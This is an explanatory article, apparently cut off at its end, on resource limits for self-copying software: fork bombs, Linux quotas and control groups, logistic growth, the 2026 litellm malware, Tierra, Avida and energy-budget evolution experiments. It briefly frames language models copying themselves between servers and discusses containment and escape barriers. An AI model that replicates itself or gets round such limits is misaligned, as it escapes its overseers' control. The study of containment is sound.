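# Resource limits on self-copying software: memory, processors, bandwidth and energy

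## How copying programs grow and what limits them

A self-copying program makes working copies of itself. If those copies can also copy themselves, the program is a replicator, and its numbers can rise very fast. Every copy needs memory, storage, processor time, network capacity and electricity, all of which are finite, so growth eventually stops. Ecologists call the largest population that an environment can sustain its carrying capacity, written K. The same idea applies to programs that evolve in a sealed block of memory, to internet worms, and to language models that copy themselves from server to server. Knowing K is not enough to judge safety, which depends on whether growth stops before the copies do serious harm.

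The simplest replicator is the fork bomb, a program that does nothing except start copies of itself. Reports of one called RABBITS, on a Burroughs 5500 computer at the University of Washington, date from 1969. The modern name comes from fork, the call that a running program (a process) uses to duplicate itself on Unix-like systems. The duplicate continues from the same point in the same loop, so it soon calls fork as well.

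### A fork bomb in 16 GB of memory

If a 1 MB program runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory and every copy starts one more copy each second, the population doubles every second and reaches 2^n copies after n seconds. The memory holds 16,384 MB, or 2^14 copies, so it is full after 14 doublings. After 7 seconds, the 128 copies take up less than 1% of the memory, and after 13 seconds half of it is still free.

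The machine becomes unusable before the fourteenth doubling finishes. The operating system and the user's other programs already hold some of the 16 GB. If they hold 4 GB, memory runs out midway through the last second. The system then starts moving data between memory and disk, which is far slower, and everything on the machine has to wait. In *oom lca*, a proposed patch to the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), Hunt (2005) reported that an ordinary user could make a Linux machine "totally unusable" this way.

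Stopping a fork bomb once it is running is hard. Kamezawa (2011), in *A forkbomb killer and mm tracking system*, described a test in which new processes appeared faster than they could be ended by pkill, a command that kills processes by name, or by the kernel's out-of-memory killer. He had to switch off the power. Corbet (2011), in *Fighting fork bombs*, explained that by the time an administrator notices a fast-forking process, it may have started a great many children and exited. The out-of-memory killer also looks for a single process to kill, when a whole family of processes is causing the problem. Kamezawa's patch kept a family tree that included dead processes, so that the kernel could remove an entire branch, but other developers worried about the overhead of maintaining it. Linux administrators can now put processes into a control group, a set that the kernel accounts for together,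 and kill the whole set by writing to one file. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, this works even while members of the group are forking.

### Process quotas

Capping the number of copies in advance is much easier. Linux has a quota on how many processes one user may have at once, and when the user reaches it, fork fails with an error. With a quota of 30, the example program stops during its fifth doubling, holding 30 MB, or about 0.2% of the memory. The program can't get round the quota by copying itself, since each new process inherits its parent's limits and counts towards the same user's total. However, according to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, the quota does not apply to processes that run as root, the administrator account.

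Control groups can also have a process quota. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives an example with a quota of 2. The user's command shell and the command that reads the process count make two processes, which is allowed. A command that needs two processes in addition to the shell fails, because the total would be three. It still fails if the shell is moved into a subgroup with no quota of its own, because the strictest limit above the subgroup applies.

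A process limit protects a machine only if it is well below the point at which another resource runs out, and default settings do not guarantee this. A new control group has no process limit until someone sets one. Systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, supplies a default of 15% of the kernel's own maximum, which openSUSE, a Linux distribution, calculates as 4,915 tasks out of 32,768. The example program would reach that in a little over 12 doublings, with about 4.8 GB in use, which would disrupt the user's work but be survivable. However, openSUSE ships with the limit set to infinity, and so does the company SUSE's enterprise system, for which SUSE's *Understanding Kernel Control Groups* gives compatibility with high-performance workloads as the reason. The kernel's maximum is also not always 32,768. A configuration file from systemd raises the range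 of process numbers to 4,194,304, and 15% of that is about 629,000, far more than the 16,384 copies that fit in memory. The real limit is often lower, because systemd takes its percentage from the smallest of several kernel limits.

### Exponential and logistic growth

Growth without limits follows the equation

dN/dt = rN

where N is the number of copies, t is time, dN/dt is the rate at which N changes, and r is the growth rate per copy, that is, the rate at which one copy makes new ones minus the rate at which copies die. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), with N₀ the number at the start and e about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69/r. Kamezawa's trouble with his removal tools is visible in r. They raised the death rate, but the birth rate was still higher, so r stayed positive and the population kept growing.

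In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst added a brake:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The new factor, 1 − N/K, is the share of the carrying capacity that is still free. When N is tiny, the factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At N = K/2 each copy multiplies at half its original rate, and at N = K growth stops. The result is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that build copies of themselves, uses the same equation for a replicator population that is running out of resources.

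The time a copying program takes to approach its carrying capacity, K, grows with the logarithm of K. Starting from a single copy, exponential growth reaches K after log₂K doublings. Logistic growth slows as it nears K and never quite reaches it, but it gets to half of K after about log₂K doubling times and to 99% of K about 6.6 doubling times later, whatever K is. Since log₂10 is about 3.3, a tenfold larger K adds only about 3.3 doubling times.

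| Memory, at 1 MB per copy | K | Doublings to K, exponential | Doubling times to 99% of K, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 16,384 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| 160 GB | 163,840 | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| 1.6 TB | 1,638,400 | 20.6 | 27.3 |
| 16 TB | 16,384,000 | 24.0 | 30.6 |

To run for 28 seconds instead of the example's 14 before filling memory, the program would need a machine with 2^28 MB, or 256 TB. For the same reason, even a rough estimate of K is useful. An error of a factor of ten in K shifts the predicted time of saturation by only three or four doublings, whereas a twofold error in the doubling time makes the predicted time wrong by a factor of two.

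Growth often stops being exponential before N nears K, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Freitas and Merkle list what continuous exponential growth requires: abundant inputs, unrestricted disposal of outputs, no geometric constraint on where replicators sit or move, and freedom from excessive mortality, predation and outside restrictions. If one of these fails, growth may become polynomial, meaning that N rises as a fixed power of time. One of their examples is machines that spread over a surface. Only those at the edge have free neighbouring sites to copy themselves into, so the population grows with the square of time. Another is a swarm of interstellar probes, which can expand only as fast as the probes travel, however quickly each one builds its successor. When growth is polynomial, the size of K affects timing much more than when it is exponential. If N grows with the square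 of time, a tenfold larger K takes about 3.2 times as long to fill, and if N grows linearly, it takes ten times as long.

### The limiting resource

A program needs several resources at once, and they do not all run out at the same time. Under Liebig's law of the minimum, an agricultural rule that Carl Sprengel stated in 1840 and Justus von Liebig made popular, the resource that is scarcest relative to need limits a crop's growth, and more of any other resource does not help. The same rule applies to programs. Dividing the supply of each resource by the amount that one copy uses gives a ceiling on the population, and K is the lowest of these ceilings.

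In the example, memory allows 16,384 copies, the process-number range of 32,768 allows about twice that, and the quota allows 4,915. The quota is the lowest limit, so K is 4,915, and doubling the memory would not change it. If the administrator lifts the quota, K rises to 16,384 and memory becomes the limiting resource.

The formula also explains how two sources that seem to contradict each other can both be right. Corbet wrote that fork bombs usually disable a machine by exhausting its memory, while according to the Linux kernel documentation, a fork bomb is likely to run out of tasks before it reaches memory restrictions. Which happens first depends on how much memory each copy uses. With 16 GB of memory and 32,768 process numbers, the two limits meet at 512 KB per copy. Larger programs fill the memory first, and smaller ones use up the process numbers first. Many fork bombs are very small,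 and under Linux a new process shares its parent's memory until one of the two writes to it (copy-on-write). According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, making the copy takes only the time and memory needed to duplicate the parent's page tables (the index of its memory) and create one new record in the kernel. If the range of process numbers is 4,194,304, the limits meet at 4 KB per copy, which is less than a real process needs, so memory or some other kernel limit is reached first.

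### Resources that copies occupy and resources that flow

A copy occupies memory and disk space until it releases them or something removes it, and meanwhile no other copy can use the same space. Processor time, bandwidth and electrical power are flows that arrive at a certain rate, and any capacity unused in one second can't be saved for the next. The Linux kernel documentation makes much the same distinction, classing memory as "stateful" and associating proportional sharing, the usual method for processor time, with "stateless" resources.

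The two kinds of resource limit growth differently. When an occupied resource is full, the next copy fails or an existing one has to go. When a flow is fully in use, copying can continue, but every copy gets a smaller share and runs more slowly. Suppose that making one copy takes a millisecond of processor time and that the machine has a single processor core. It can then make at most 1,000 copies a second. The example program reaches about 1,000 copies after ten seconds, and from then on the population grows by a steady 1,000 a second instead of doubling each second. It fills the 16 GB after about 25 seconds instead of 14. With 160 GB it would take nearly three minutes instead of 17 seconds. The saturated flow changes the growth from exponential to linear, but the growth still ends because memory runs out. A fork bomb whose copies never pause between forks reaches the linear stage almost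 at once, as soon as every core is busy.

A flow, such as processor time or bandwidth, sets a maximum population if each copy needs a minimum share to keep working. A server that must answer within a second is useless at a thousandth of its normal speed, even though its process still exists. In such cases the maximum population, K, is the total flow divided by the smallest useful share, and it counts only working copies.

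Administrators can also divide a flow, such as processor time, between groups of processes. If two control groups have equal weights and are competing for the processor, each gets half the time, no matter how many processes it contains. Ten thousand copies in one group must share that group's half, so a fork bomb cannot reduce the other group's share by making more copies. A quota on processes does not guarantee this protection, because thirty copies that keep retrying a failed fork can occupy every core of an ordinary laptop.

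### Overshoot and other departures from the logistic curve

A population overshoots when it grows past its carrying capacity, K, and then falls back. *Toxin–antitoxins and sigma factors may optimize the fitness of free-living bacteria* recounts Malthus's view that this is normal: populations outgrow their means of subsistence, and deaths bring them back down. The logistic equation cannot produce overshoot in a population that starts small, because its growth rate adjusts instantly to the current population size. Overshoot requires a delay between the use of a resource and the effect of the shortage on growth.

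Copy-on-write creates such a delay. Suppose a fresh copy of the 1 MB program uses only 64 KB until it begins to write to its memory. Process limits aside, 16 GB has room for 262,144 fresh copies, sixteen times as many as it can hold once each uses its full megabyte. When the copies start writing, the system is already running far more of them than it can support. In a biological population the survivors might settle near K, but a computer may freeze, and restarting it leaves no copies running. If the program has left something on the disk that starts it again, growth resumes from one copy.

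Growth under a quota departs from the logistic curve in the opposite direction, with no gradual slowdown. The last permitted copy is as easy to make as the first, and the next attempt fails, so growth is exponential until it stops abruptly. Anyone watching for the logistic curve's slowdown at half of K would not see it.

K can also change. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* objects to picturing the environment as a jug with a fixed volume, because in the logistic model K depends on birth and death rates as well as on the surroundings. For example, if a machine has room for M copies, each copy makes b new ones per second while there is space, and a removal tool kills each copy with probability m per second, the population settles at M(1 − m/b). Removal at half the birth rate halves K, and removal at the full birth rate reduces it to zero.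 K can also rise. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* notes that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of carrying capacities for humanity, and that the world's population passed every one of them. For software, the obvious ways to raise K are to make the program smaller, so that each copy needs less, and to gain access to more hosts, the computers or other devices on which copies run. A figure for K applies to a given program on a given set of machines.

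### The harmful population size

Whether a resource limit prevents harm also depends on the harmful population size, which is the number of copies at which a particular harm occurs. If this size is above K, the largest population the resources can support, growth stops before there are enough copies to cause the harm, though the program could still cause it in another way. If it is below K, the limit comes too late, and the time available for a response is the time the population takes to reach the harmful size. One program can have several harmful population sizes, one for each kind of harm. In Tierra, an experiment of the early 1990s with programs competing for a fixed block of memory, no population inside the block was large enough to harm anything outside it. SQL Slammer, an internet worm of 2003, disrupted networks with the traffic its copies generated as they spread.

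In March 2026, the same malware overloaded two computers at very different numbers of processes. Attackers had published a poisoned version of litellm, a Python library for calling language models from many providers. FutureSearch, whose engineer found the malware when a laptop froze, described it in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The package contained a file that runs every time Python starts. That file launched another Python process, which ran the file again, creating an accidental fork bomb. A summary of the company's account on daily.dev (2026) puts the number of processes at 11,000. Even at 5 MB each, they would need 55 GB of memory, more than most laptops have, so memory probably ran out first. On another victim's Mac, the limiting resource was the number of processes. In *Malware Ran on My Mac Today*, yhc509 reports counting more than a thousand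 of them and being unable to open a new command shell because fork failed. That user had restarted the machine three or four times, and it froze again whenever the program that loaded the malware started.

The harmful population size for freezing a computer was therefore in the thousands, and a quota or a process-sharing rule could have kept the population below it. But the malware's purpose was theft. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers' server. One copy is enough to do this, so the harmful population size for theft is one. No limit on memory or on the number of processes can bring K below one and leave the machine usable. Controls on what a single process may read and where it may send data do limit theft.

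The growth in the number of processes worked against the attackers. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer and done much more damage without the bug (InfoQ, 2026). FutureSearch described its own losses as minimal. A process quota strict enough to keep the laptop responsive would have left the credentials just as exposed and would probably have removed the symptom that made the engineer investigate.

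## Tierra: programs competing for a fixed block of memory

Tierra is a simulated computer that Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote in late 1989 to find out whether self-copying programs would evolve if they sometimes made errors. It starts with a single hand-written program that only copies itself, and its descendants fill a fixed block of memory. In Ray's first run, on a laptop on 3 January 1990, the programs filled the memory within minutes. Most of their evolution happened after their numbers had stopped growing.

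### The memory, the processor and the reaper

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray calls the block of memory the soup. It usually holds about 60,000 instructions. The first program, the ancestor, is 80 instructions long. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a free block of that length, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction then turns the block into an independent program with its own simulated processor. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it does not measure itself again.

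The simulated processors wait in a circular queue for short turns on the real one. The experimenter can make every turn equally long or base its length on the program's length, and this choice strongly affected the results.

A program can write only to its own block and the block it is filling, but it can read and run code anywhere in the soup. The simulator also introduces errors by flipping about one random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed and about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Such changes would almost always break an ordinary program, but some altered Tierra programs still work because Ray's machine language has only 32 instructions and every five-bit pattern is one of them.

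When the soup fills to a set level, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It keeps them in a second queue, with newborns at the bottom, and always deletes the one at the top. A program that makes errors moves up the queue, and one that successfully carries out certain difficult instructions moves down, but the risk of deletion generally rises with age.

### Working out the carrying capacity

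A first estimate of the carrying capacity, K, is the size of the soup divided by the length of a program, or 60,000 / 80 = 750. However, a program that is copying itself occupies two blocks, its own and the unfinished copy's, and the ancestor is copying almost all the time. The cost per copy is therefore about 160 instructions of memory:

K ≈ memory / (2 × program length) = 60,000 / 160 = 375

Ray reports about 375 programs in a full soup. The formula also works for a larger soup. For 131,072 instructions it gives 819, and Adami's *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* puts the number at around 800. But Ray also writes that the reaper starts when the soup is 80% full, which would leave room for only 300 programs and their unfinished copies. Ray's later report, *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), omits the 80% threshold and counts 375 adults and 375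 "embryonic" daughters, which exactly fill the 60,000 instructions.

Filling the soup takes about 400,000 executed instructions. According to Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, the first run executed twelve million an hour, so this took about two minutes. One real processor did all the work and each birth took a little over 800 instructions, so the population grew roughly linearly in real time until lack of memory stopped it.

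### Evolution in a full memory

Once the soup is full, every birth requires a death. The total can't rise, but one kind of program can still replace another. Adami, a physicist who later helped to build a related system called Avida, worked out the condition for this. Let α be the processor time that a program gets in each round of the queue, divided by the time it needs to make one copy. Leaving aside mutations and small corrections for errors, the number of offspring in its lifetime is

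d = α / ⟨α⟩

where ⟨α⟩ is the average of α over the whole soup. The average program leaves one offspring, which agrees with Ray's observation that programs in a newly filled soup generally reproduced once before dying. A program whose α is 10% above average leaves 1.1. While it is still rare, its numbers grow more than a hundredfold in 50 generations, in a population whose total size does not change at all.

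If all turns are equally long, a program can raise α most easily by being shorter, because it then has less to copy. The first successful mutants in Ray's initial run had 79 instructions. In later runs that favoured small size, programs shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions, in as little as 300 million executed instructions. The 22-instruction program executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. By the formula above, a soup of 60,000 instructions has room for about 1,360 programs of that shortest length, so evolution had more than tripled K without any extra memory.

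Ray's other runs suggest that the programs became shorter because of how processor time was shared, not because memory was scarce. When he changed the length of the programs' turns on the processor, with memory just as scarce, long programs took over. The reaper also does not remove a long program any sooner for taking up more space.

| Processor sharing favours | Program lengths that evolved | Room in a soup of 60,000 |
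|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 22 to 30 | 1,000 to 1,360 |
| Neither | 400 to 800, after a long period in the eighties | 37 to 75 |
| Long programs | Usually the upper hundreds; over 23,000 in one run | A few dozen; one |

In one run, programs that reserved larger blocks of memory got longer turns on the processor. After fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a program with 36 instructions of code that reserved a block of 72. It didn't need half of that block as memory, but reserving it doubled the program's share of the processor. The program also copied itself more efficiently than the ancestor, copying three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one.

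Selection in Tierra favoured whatever made copying faster. Programs used less memory when shorter ones were quicker to copy, and wasted it when a bigger block brought more processor time. An administrator who wants copying programs to use less of a resource has to make sure that using it slows a program's own copying, because scarcity alone won't reliably reduce use.

Adami used the same principle to get programs to do arithmetic, giving extra processor time to any that read two numbers and wrote out their sum. In one run, programs that could add came to dominate the full soup after about 453 million instructions. He also found that, regardless of the supply of memory or processor time, a population stops reproducing if mutations typically hit a program before it has produced its first offspring. At the highest of his eight mutation rates, nine out of ten populations died out soon after they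 started.

### Parasites, resistant hosts and cycles

Programs also came to use each other's code as a resource. The ancestor marks the parts of its code with short patterns, and one flipped bit can turn the pattern at the start of its copying routine into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. When one of these short programs calls the missing routine, the simulator searches nearby memory, generally up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find the routine in a neighbour. Programs may run each other's code, so the short program can then use the neighbour's routine to copy itself. Ray called these programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

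The parasite does no direct damage to its host, the program whose routine it uses. It competes with the host for space and wins where short programs have the advantage. However, parasites are limited by the amount of copying code within reach. As they replace hosts, more of their calls fail, and each failure counts as an error that moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. The parasites die off, the hosts recover, and the cycle starts again, as with predators and prey. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, described the parasites as "starved for information". The carrying capacity for parasites therefore rises and falls with the number of hosts, even though the size of the soup is fixed. Adami reports that parasite invasions eradicated up to 90% of the species in a soup.

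Some hosts became resistant. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor, but when Ray put it next to a certain 79-instruction host, it reproduced a little and then disappeared. Levy explains that resistant hosts no longer left a record of their size and position in the processor, and the parasite needed that record. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite got past this defence, but the fourteen other parasites of that length that Ray tested all failed.

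Another 80-instruction program, a "hyper-parasite", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the size and position stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, and from then on that processor copied the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions but could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Programs of 27 instructions then evolved that occupied the memory between them and took over their processors.

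Parasites could also preserve variety in a full soup. With mutation turned off, Ray started a soup with programs of twenty different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, sixteen lengths survived, including the parasite's.

### Why the programs could not escape

According to Levy, Ray originally planned to evolve real machine code on a physically isolated personal computer, labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, artificial life researchers at Los Alamos, persuaded him to simulate a computer instead.

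Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gave three reasons for using a simulated computer. The most urgent was that evolving machine code might produce viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. A simulated computer could also be moved to new hardware, and its language could tolerate mutations. Programs written in that language cannot run on a real computer, which treats them as data, like a text file. Ray (1996) even claimed that this gave "absolute security".

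This argument does not depend on the size of the soup. A soup ten times larger would hold ten times as many programs, but they still couldn't run anywhere else. If the soup held real machine code, a small K would be little protection, because one copy reaching another computer would be enough to start a new population there.

"Absolute" is too strong, because the barrier holds only if the simulator has no flaw that lets a program write outside the soup and nobody gives the programs a real machine to run on. Ray himself suggested building chips that would run the best versions of his language directly, and translating evolved code back into ordinary machine code, either of which would remove the barrier. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he planned to remove the ability to reproduce from any program that went to users, and to prevent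 it from mutating.

That proposal was for a version of Tierra spread over thousands of networked computers, and there a resource limit did help protect outsiders. Ray (1995) explained in *Containment* that the programs would never touch the real network. The simulator, which does not evolve, would carry their messages as harmless data, much as a mail program does. The messages would still take up bandwidth, so a mutant that sent them constantly could slow down other people's traffic without escaping. Ray therefore planned a hard limit on how much each program could send. If traffic was still too heavy, he would charge programs for access so that they evolved to use less of it.

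### A limit and deaths supplied by the designer

Programs in Tierra can't multiply faster than the reaper can delete them, whereas Kamezawa's fork bomb multiplied faster than his tools could remove it. The difference is that Tierra handles births and deaths in the same loop. After each program's turn, the simulator checks how much memory is free. If there is too little, it deletes programs until there is enough before it gives anyone another turn, so faster copying only makes the reaper run more often.

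Tierra needed the reaper to kill programs because a self-copying program is an endless loop and does not wear out on a reliable computer. Ray expected that without the reaper, the programs would fill the soup and lock up the system, since none of them could get a free block for its next copy. His 1995 report lists other researchers' solutions for similar systems. One made errors more frequent with age until the program died, another allowed each program six attempts at reproduction, and a third killed programs in crowded areas.

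Tierra is good evidence that a limit enforced from outside can hold while the programs inside evolve. Over billions of instructions, the programs never got more memory than Ray had set aside, and they had no instruction that could enlarge the soup or switch off the reaper. But they exploited what the rules allowed. Programs could run one another's code, and parasites evolved that did so. In the run where a larger block meant more processor time, a program reserved memory it did not need. The reaper released a program's memory without erasing the code in it. Parasites made copying errors that mixed code from different programs, probably including dead ones, and evolution continued when Ray switched mutation off.

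The result is much weaker evidence about replicators on ordinary networks, where no single authority controls both the memory and which programs die. Copying in Tierra also uses only simulated processor time. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) contrasts this with a program that has to pay Bitcoin for each new server.

### Time, memory and bloat

A shortage can kill simulated organisms directly, without a reaper. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) studied simulated foragers that die only when they run out of food. Each forager carries a small program built from six kinds of instruction, which include four for looking in different directions, one for moving and one for reproducing. Its memory holds at most 27 instructions, and it can execute between one and six per cycle, depending on the experiment. Each run began with 400 random programs, and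 most lasted 10,000 or 50,000 generations.

The foragers live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Every cell regains one unit of food per time step, and a forager uses three. In a companion paper on the same model, Stevenson (2022), in *Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model*, calculated K as the food supply divided by the need:

K = 50 × 50 × 1 / 3 ≈ 833

This is the population that the food could support. The actual number of foragers depended on how well their programs used the food. Stable populations formed at every computing limit from one to six instructions per cycle, but tighter limits generally meant smaller populations, and the effect grew as births required more food. A forager with six instructions per cycle can look in all four directions, move and reproduce in one cycle, while a forager with one instruction per cycle needs six cycles to do the same and uses up food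 in each.

More memory could raise the population. When foragers executed one instruction per cycle and each birth used up food, the winning programs were one "reproduce" followed by a string of "move" instructions. Programs with more moves displaced those with fewer until program length approached the memory limit. In a sample run, the population rose slowly as the programs lengthened. A longer program spends more of its time foraging between births. In Tierra, longer programs lowered K because they took space from a shared block. Here each forager has its own memory and the shared resource is food, so a longer program takes no memory from its neighbours and may use the food better.

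Some mutants lost the "reproduce" instruction. Stevenson found them slightly fitter than the fertile programs they came from, and their numbers grew even though they could not copy themselves. In two of the runs in the 2022 paper, they ended up as more than half of the population. A population at its carrying capacity may therefore contain many programs that cannot replicate.

When births used no food and never failed for lack of fertility, the population settled well above 833. In an example with one instruction per cycle, 92% of the foragers died and were replaced each cycle. The formula assumes that every forager gets its three units of food and survives. Most of these got less and starved, but replacing them used no food. Dividing supply by need gives the number of copies that can survive, but many more can exist at any moment if making them takes few enough resources. Unlike a fork bomb,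 which overshoots only briefly, Stevenson's foragers stayed above K indefinitely.

The same conditions produced bloat, code that a program carries but never runs. In one run with two instructions per cycle, the two-instruction program "reproduce, move" dominated for 20,000 generations. Longer programs then replaced it, although they executed the same instructions. Each newborn could have at most one mutation, and in a longer program that mutation was more likely to hit code that never ran. Stevenson tested this explanation by giving every instruction its own chance of mutating, and the longer programs lost their advantage. Where foragers did execute the extra code, it used up their limited computing time, and shorter programs replaced them.

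## Programs that evolve on a fixed compute or energy budget

Programs in Tierra shrank because shorter ones copied faster. Later experimenters changed what programs compete for, either by rewarding useful computation with extra processor time or by making every instruction use energy. Their worlds all set a fixed limit on the number of programs, and the supply of processor time or energy determines which kinds make up the population.

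### Avida: fixed places and shared processor time

Avida, which researchers at Caltech created in 1993, divides its world into a fixed number of cells. Each cell holds at most one program, whatever its length, so the carrying capacity equals the number of cells. When a program reproduces, the simulator puts the offspring in a cell and deletes any program already there, so Avida needs no separate reaper routine to remove programs.

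Processor time serves as the programs' energy supply. Adami, in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, compares it to the carbon source that feeds bacteria in a dish, except that nothing can substitute for it. In each "update", the unit of time, the average program executes 30 instructions. A world of 3,000 programs therefore executes 90,000 instructions per update, divided among the programs in proportion to a score called merit. Longer programs start with more merit, which cancels the advantage that short programs had in Tierra. As in Adami's runs with Tierra, programs can get more processor time by computing, in this case by performing logical operations on numbers.

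Suppose that one program among 3,000 equals doubles its merit. It now executes about 60 instructions per update and copies itself twice as fast. Once its descendants have filled the world, each executes about 30 again, because merit only determines how a fixed supply of processor time is divided. Competition for larger shares still made programs longer and more capable. According to Adami, ancestors of 20 instructions that could only copy themselves evolved into programs of several hundred instructions that performed many of the 78 rewarded operations.

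### Several limited resources at once

If the reward for an operation never runs out, the fastest copier eventually takes over the whole world. Chow (2005), in *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, used rewards that could run out. Each of nine logical operations had its own resource, and every program that performed an operation left less of the matching resource for the others. Each resource flowed in at a constant rate and drained away at 1% per update, so an unused pool settled at about 100 times the inflow per update.

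Each world held 3,000 programs of 100 instructions and ran for 400,000 updates. Chow tried seven inflow rates, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, with 25 runs at each, and counted a cluster of closely related programs as a species. Diversity was highest at intermediate inflows. Worlds ended with an average of about 3.5 species at 10 units per update and about three at 100 or 1,000 units, while the average stayed near one at 0.1 units. Doubling the run length at 0.1 and 10 units made little difference.

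Chow explains this by comparing the reward for an operation with the time it takes. When a resource is very scarce, the reward is too small to justify the time. When resources are plentiful, the ones already in use do not run short, and a program gains more by copying itself more efficiently than by taking up another operation. At intermediate levels, popular resources are depleted, and a program does better by switching to a neglected one. No run reached nine species, one for each resource, partly because many species used several resources and some operations were hard to evolve.

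The species could also recover from near-extinction. In a world with six species, Chow switched off mutation and reintroduced each species in turn, in small numbers, among the other five. Each time, the population returned to the same proportions. A species multiplies fastest when it is rare, because the resource it prefers is then almost unused. Deleting most copies of one kind of program in such a world would therefore do little to remove it.

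The total stayed at 3,000 programs at every inflow because it was determined by the number of cells. Every program in Avida receives a basic share of processor time even if it computes nothing, so programs that earn no rewards reproduce slowly but do not starve, unlike Stevenson's foragers. The nine resources influenced how many kinds of program could coexist. World size affected diversity only in small worlds. In worlds of 30 or 100 programs, chance often eliminated a new species before it could establish itself.

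### Scarcity and harder operations

A shortage can also make programs more likely to evolve a way to use a resource that is hard to exploit. Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, studied how often Avida programs evolved EQU, the hardest of the nine operations. EQU compares two numbers and marks the positions where their bits agree, which takes at least 19 coordinated instructions. The worlds had 3,600 cells, all full from the start. Within 100,000 updates, EQU evolved in 67 of 200 populations when the rewards never ran out, and in 167 of 200 when each resource was limited to an inflow of 100 units per update.

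In the limited worlds, a program that performed an operation took 0.25% of the matching pool, up to a maximum of one unit. If it took A units, its speed rose by a factor of

2^(V × A)

where V is the difficulty of the operation, from 1 for the easiest to 5 for EQU. At an inflow of 10, an untouched pool settles at about 1,000 units. The first program to perform EQU gets its full unit and runs 32 times as fast. At an inflow of 1, the pool holds only about 100 units, so the program gets a quarter of a unit and runs about 2.4 times as fast. As more programs use the pool, the reward falls for all of them.

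Diversity peaked at an inflow of about 10, as in Chow's worlds, but EQU evolved most often at 100. Walker compared four inflow rates and found EQU in 171 of 200 populations at 100 units and in only 141 at 10. The typical program performed six operations at an inflow of 100 and only two at 10. EQU evolves from code for simpler operations, so programs that perform only two of them have less of the code it can evolve from.

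Unlimited resources hindered the evolution of EQU for a different reason. Mutations that add EQU often break a simpler operation. If resources never run out, a program that loses the simpler operation loses a large reward. If many programs are already sharing that operation's resource, the reward is small and the loss hardly matters. Walker found strong evidence that this smaller loss helped EQU to evolve. A moderate shortage of the resources already in use thus made programs more likely to start using a new one, but a severe shortage made it less likely again.

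### One energy budget for running, stealing and copying

Rewards in Avida change how fast a program runs, but programs cannot run out of energy and stop. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave each program a store of energy that it used for everything it did. They started with 16,384 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a 1970s processor. In each round, the simulator paired up the programs, joined each pair into a 64-byte tape and ran both at once. A program reproduced by overwriting its partner with its own code. Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes without anyone designing them.

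Every program receives 24 units of energy per round, can store at most 255 and uses one unit for each instruction. The partner with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction. If two partners hold 200 and 50 units, the one with 200 has a four in five chance. In the study's simplified calculation, a copy uses 11 units, one for each byte of an efficient hand-written copier, so a program that copies itself once per round can save 13.

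Programs could also evolve to use an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but loses 20% of it on the way. With a theft of 16 units, the sums are as follows:

| | Energy gained per round |
|---|---|
| Neither program steals | 13 each |
| One steals | 25.8 for the thief, −3 for its partner |
| Both steal | 9.8 each |

An individual always gains more by stealing, yet theft stayed at low levels even when the simulator chose partners at random. Programs that stole heavily drained the energy they needed to finish copying themselves. Still, in a set of runs that made STEAL easier to evolve, thieves averaged about a fifth of the population, and making theft more or less wasteful had no clear effect on their share.

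Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to show that waste alone does not stop theft. They varied only the order of events. Thieves took over when the program to be copied was chosen based on the energy each of the two held after an encounter, and honest programs won when it was chosen based on the energy they held before. In the Z80 world, the programs' own code determined how and when they copied themselves, so the order could also evolve.

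The distribution of energy also mattered. When some places received much more than others and programs were paired with partners from anywhere in the world, the programs remained simple and short of energy. When programs met only their neighbours, efficient copiers appeared in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. The number of programs was fixed at 16,384, so the energy supply affected only what they could do and how well they copied.

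In another experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold, and they had to earn the rest by adding numbers. The higher the threshold, the fewer sums they solved. As with EQU in Avida, programs were more likely to evolve a difficult way of earning energy when easily obtained energy was scarce.

### Programs that halt early

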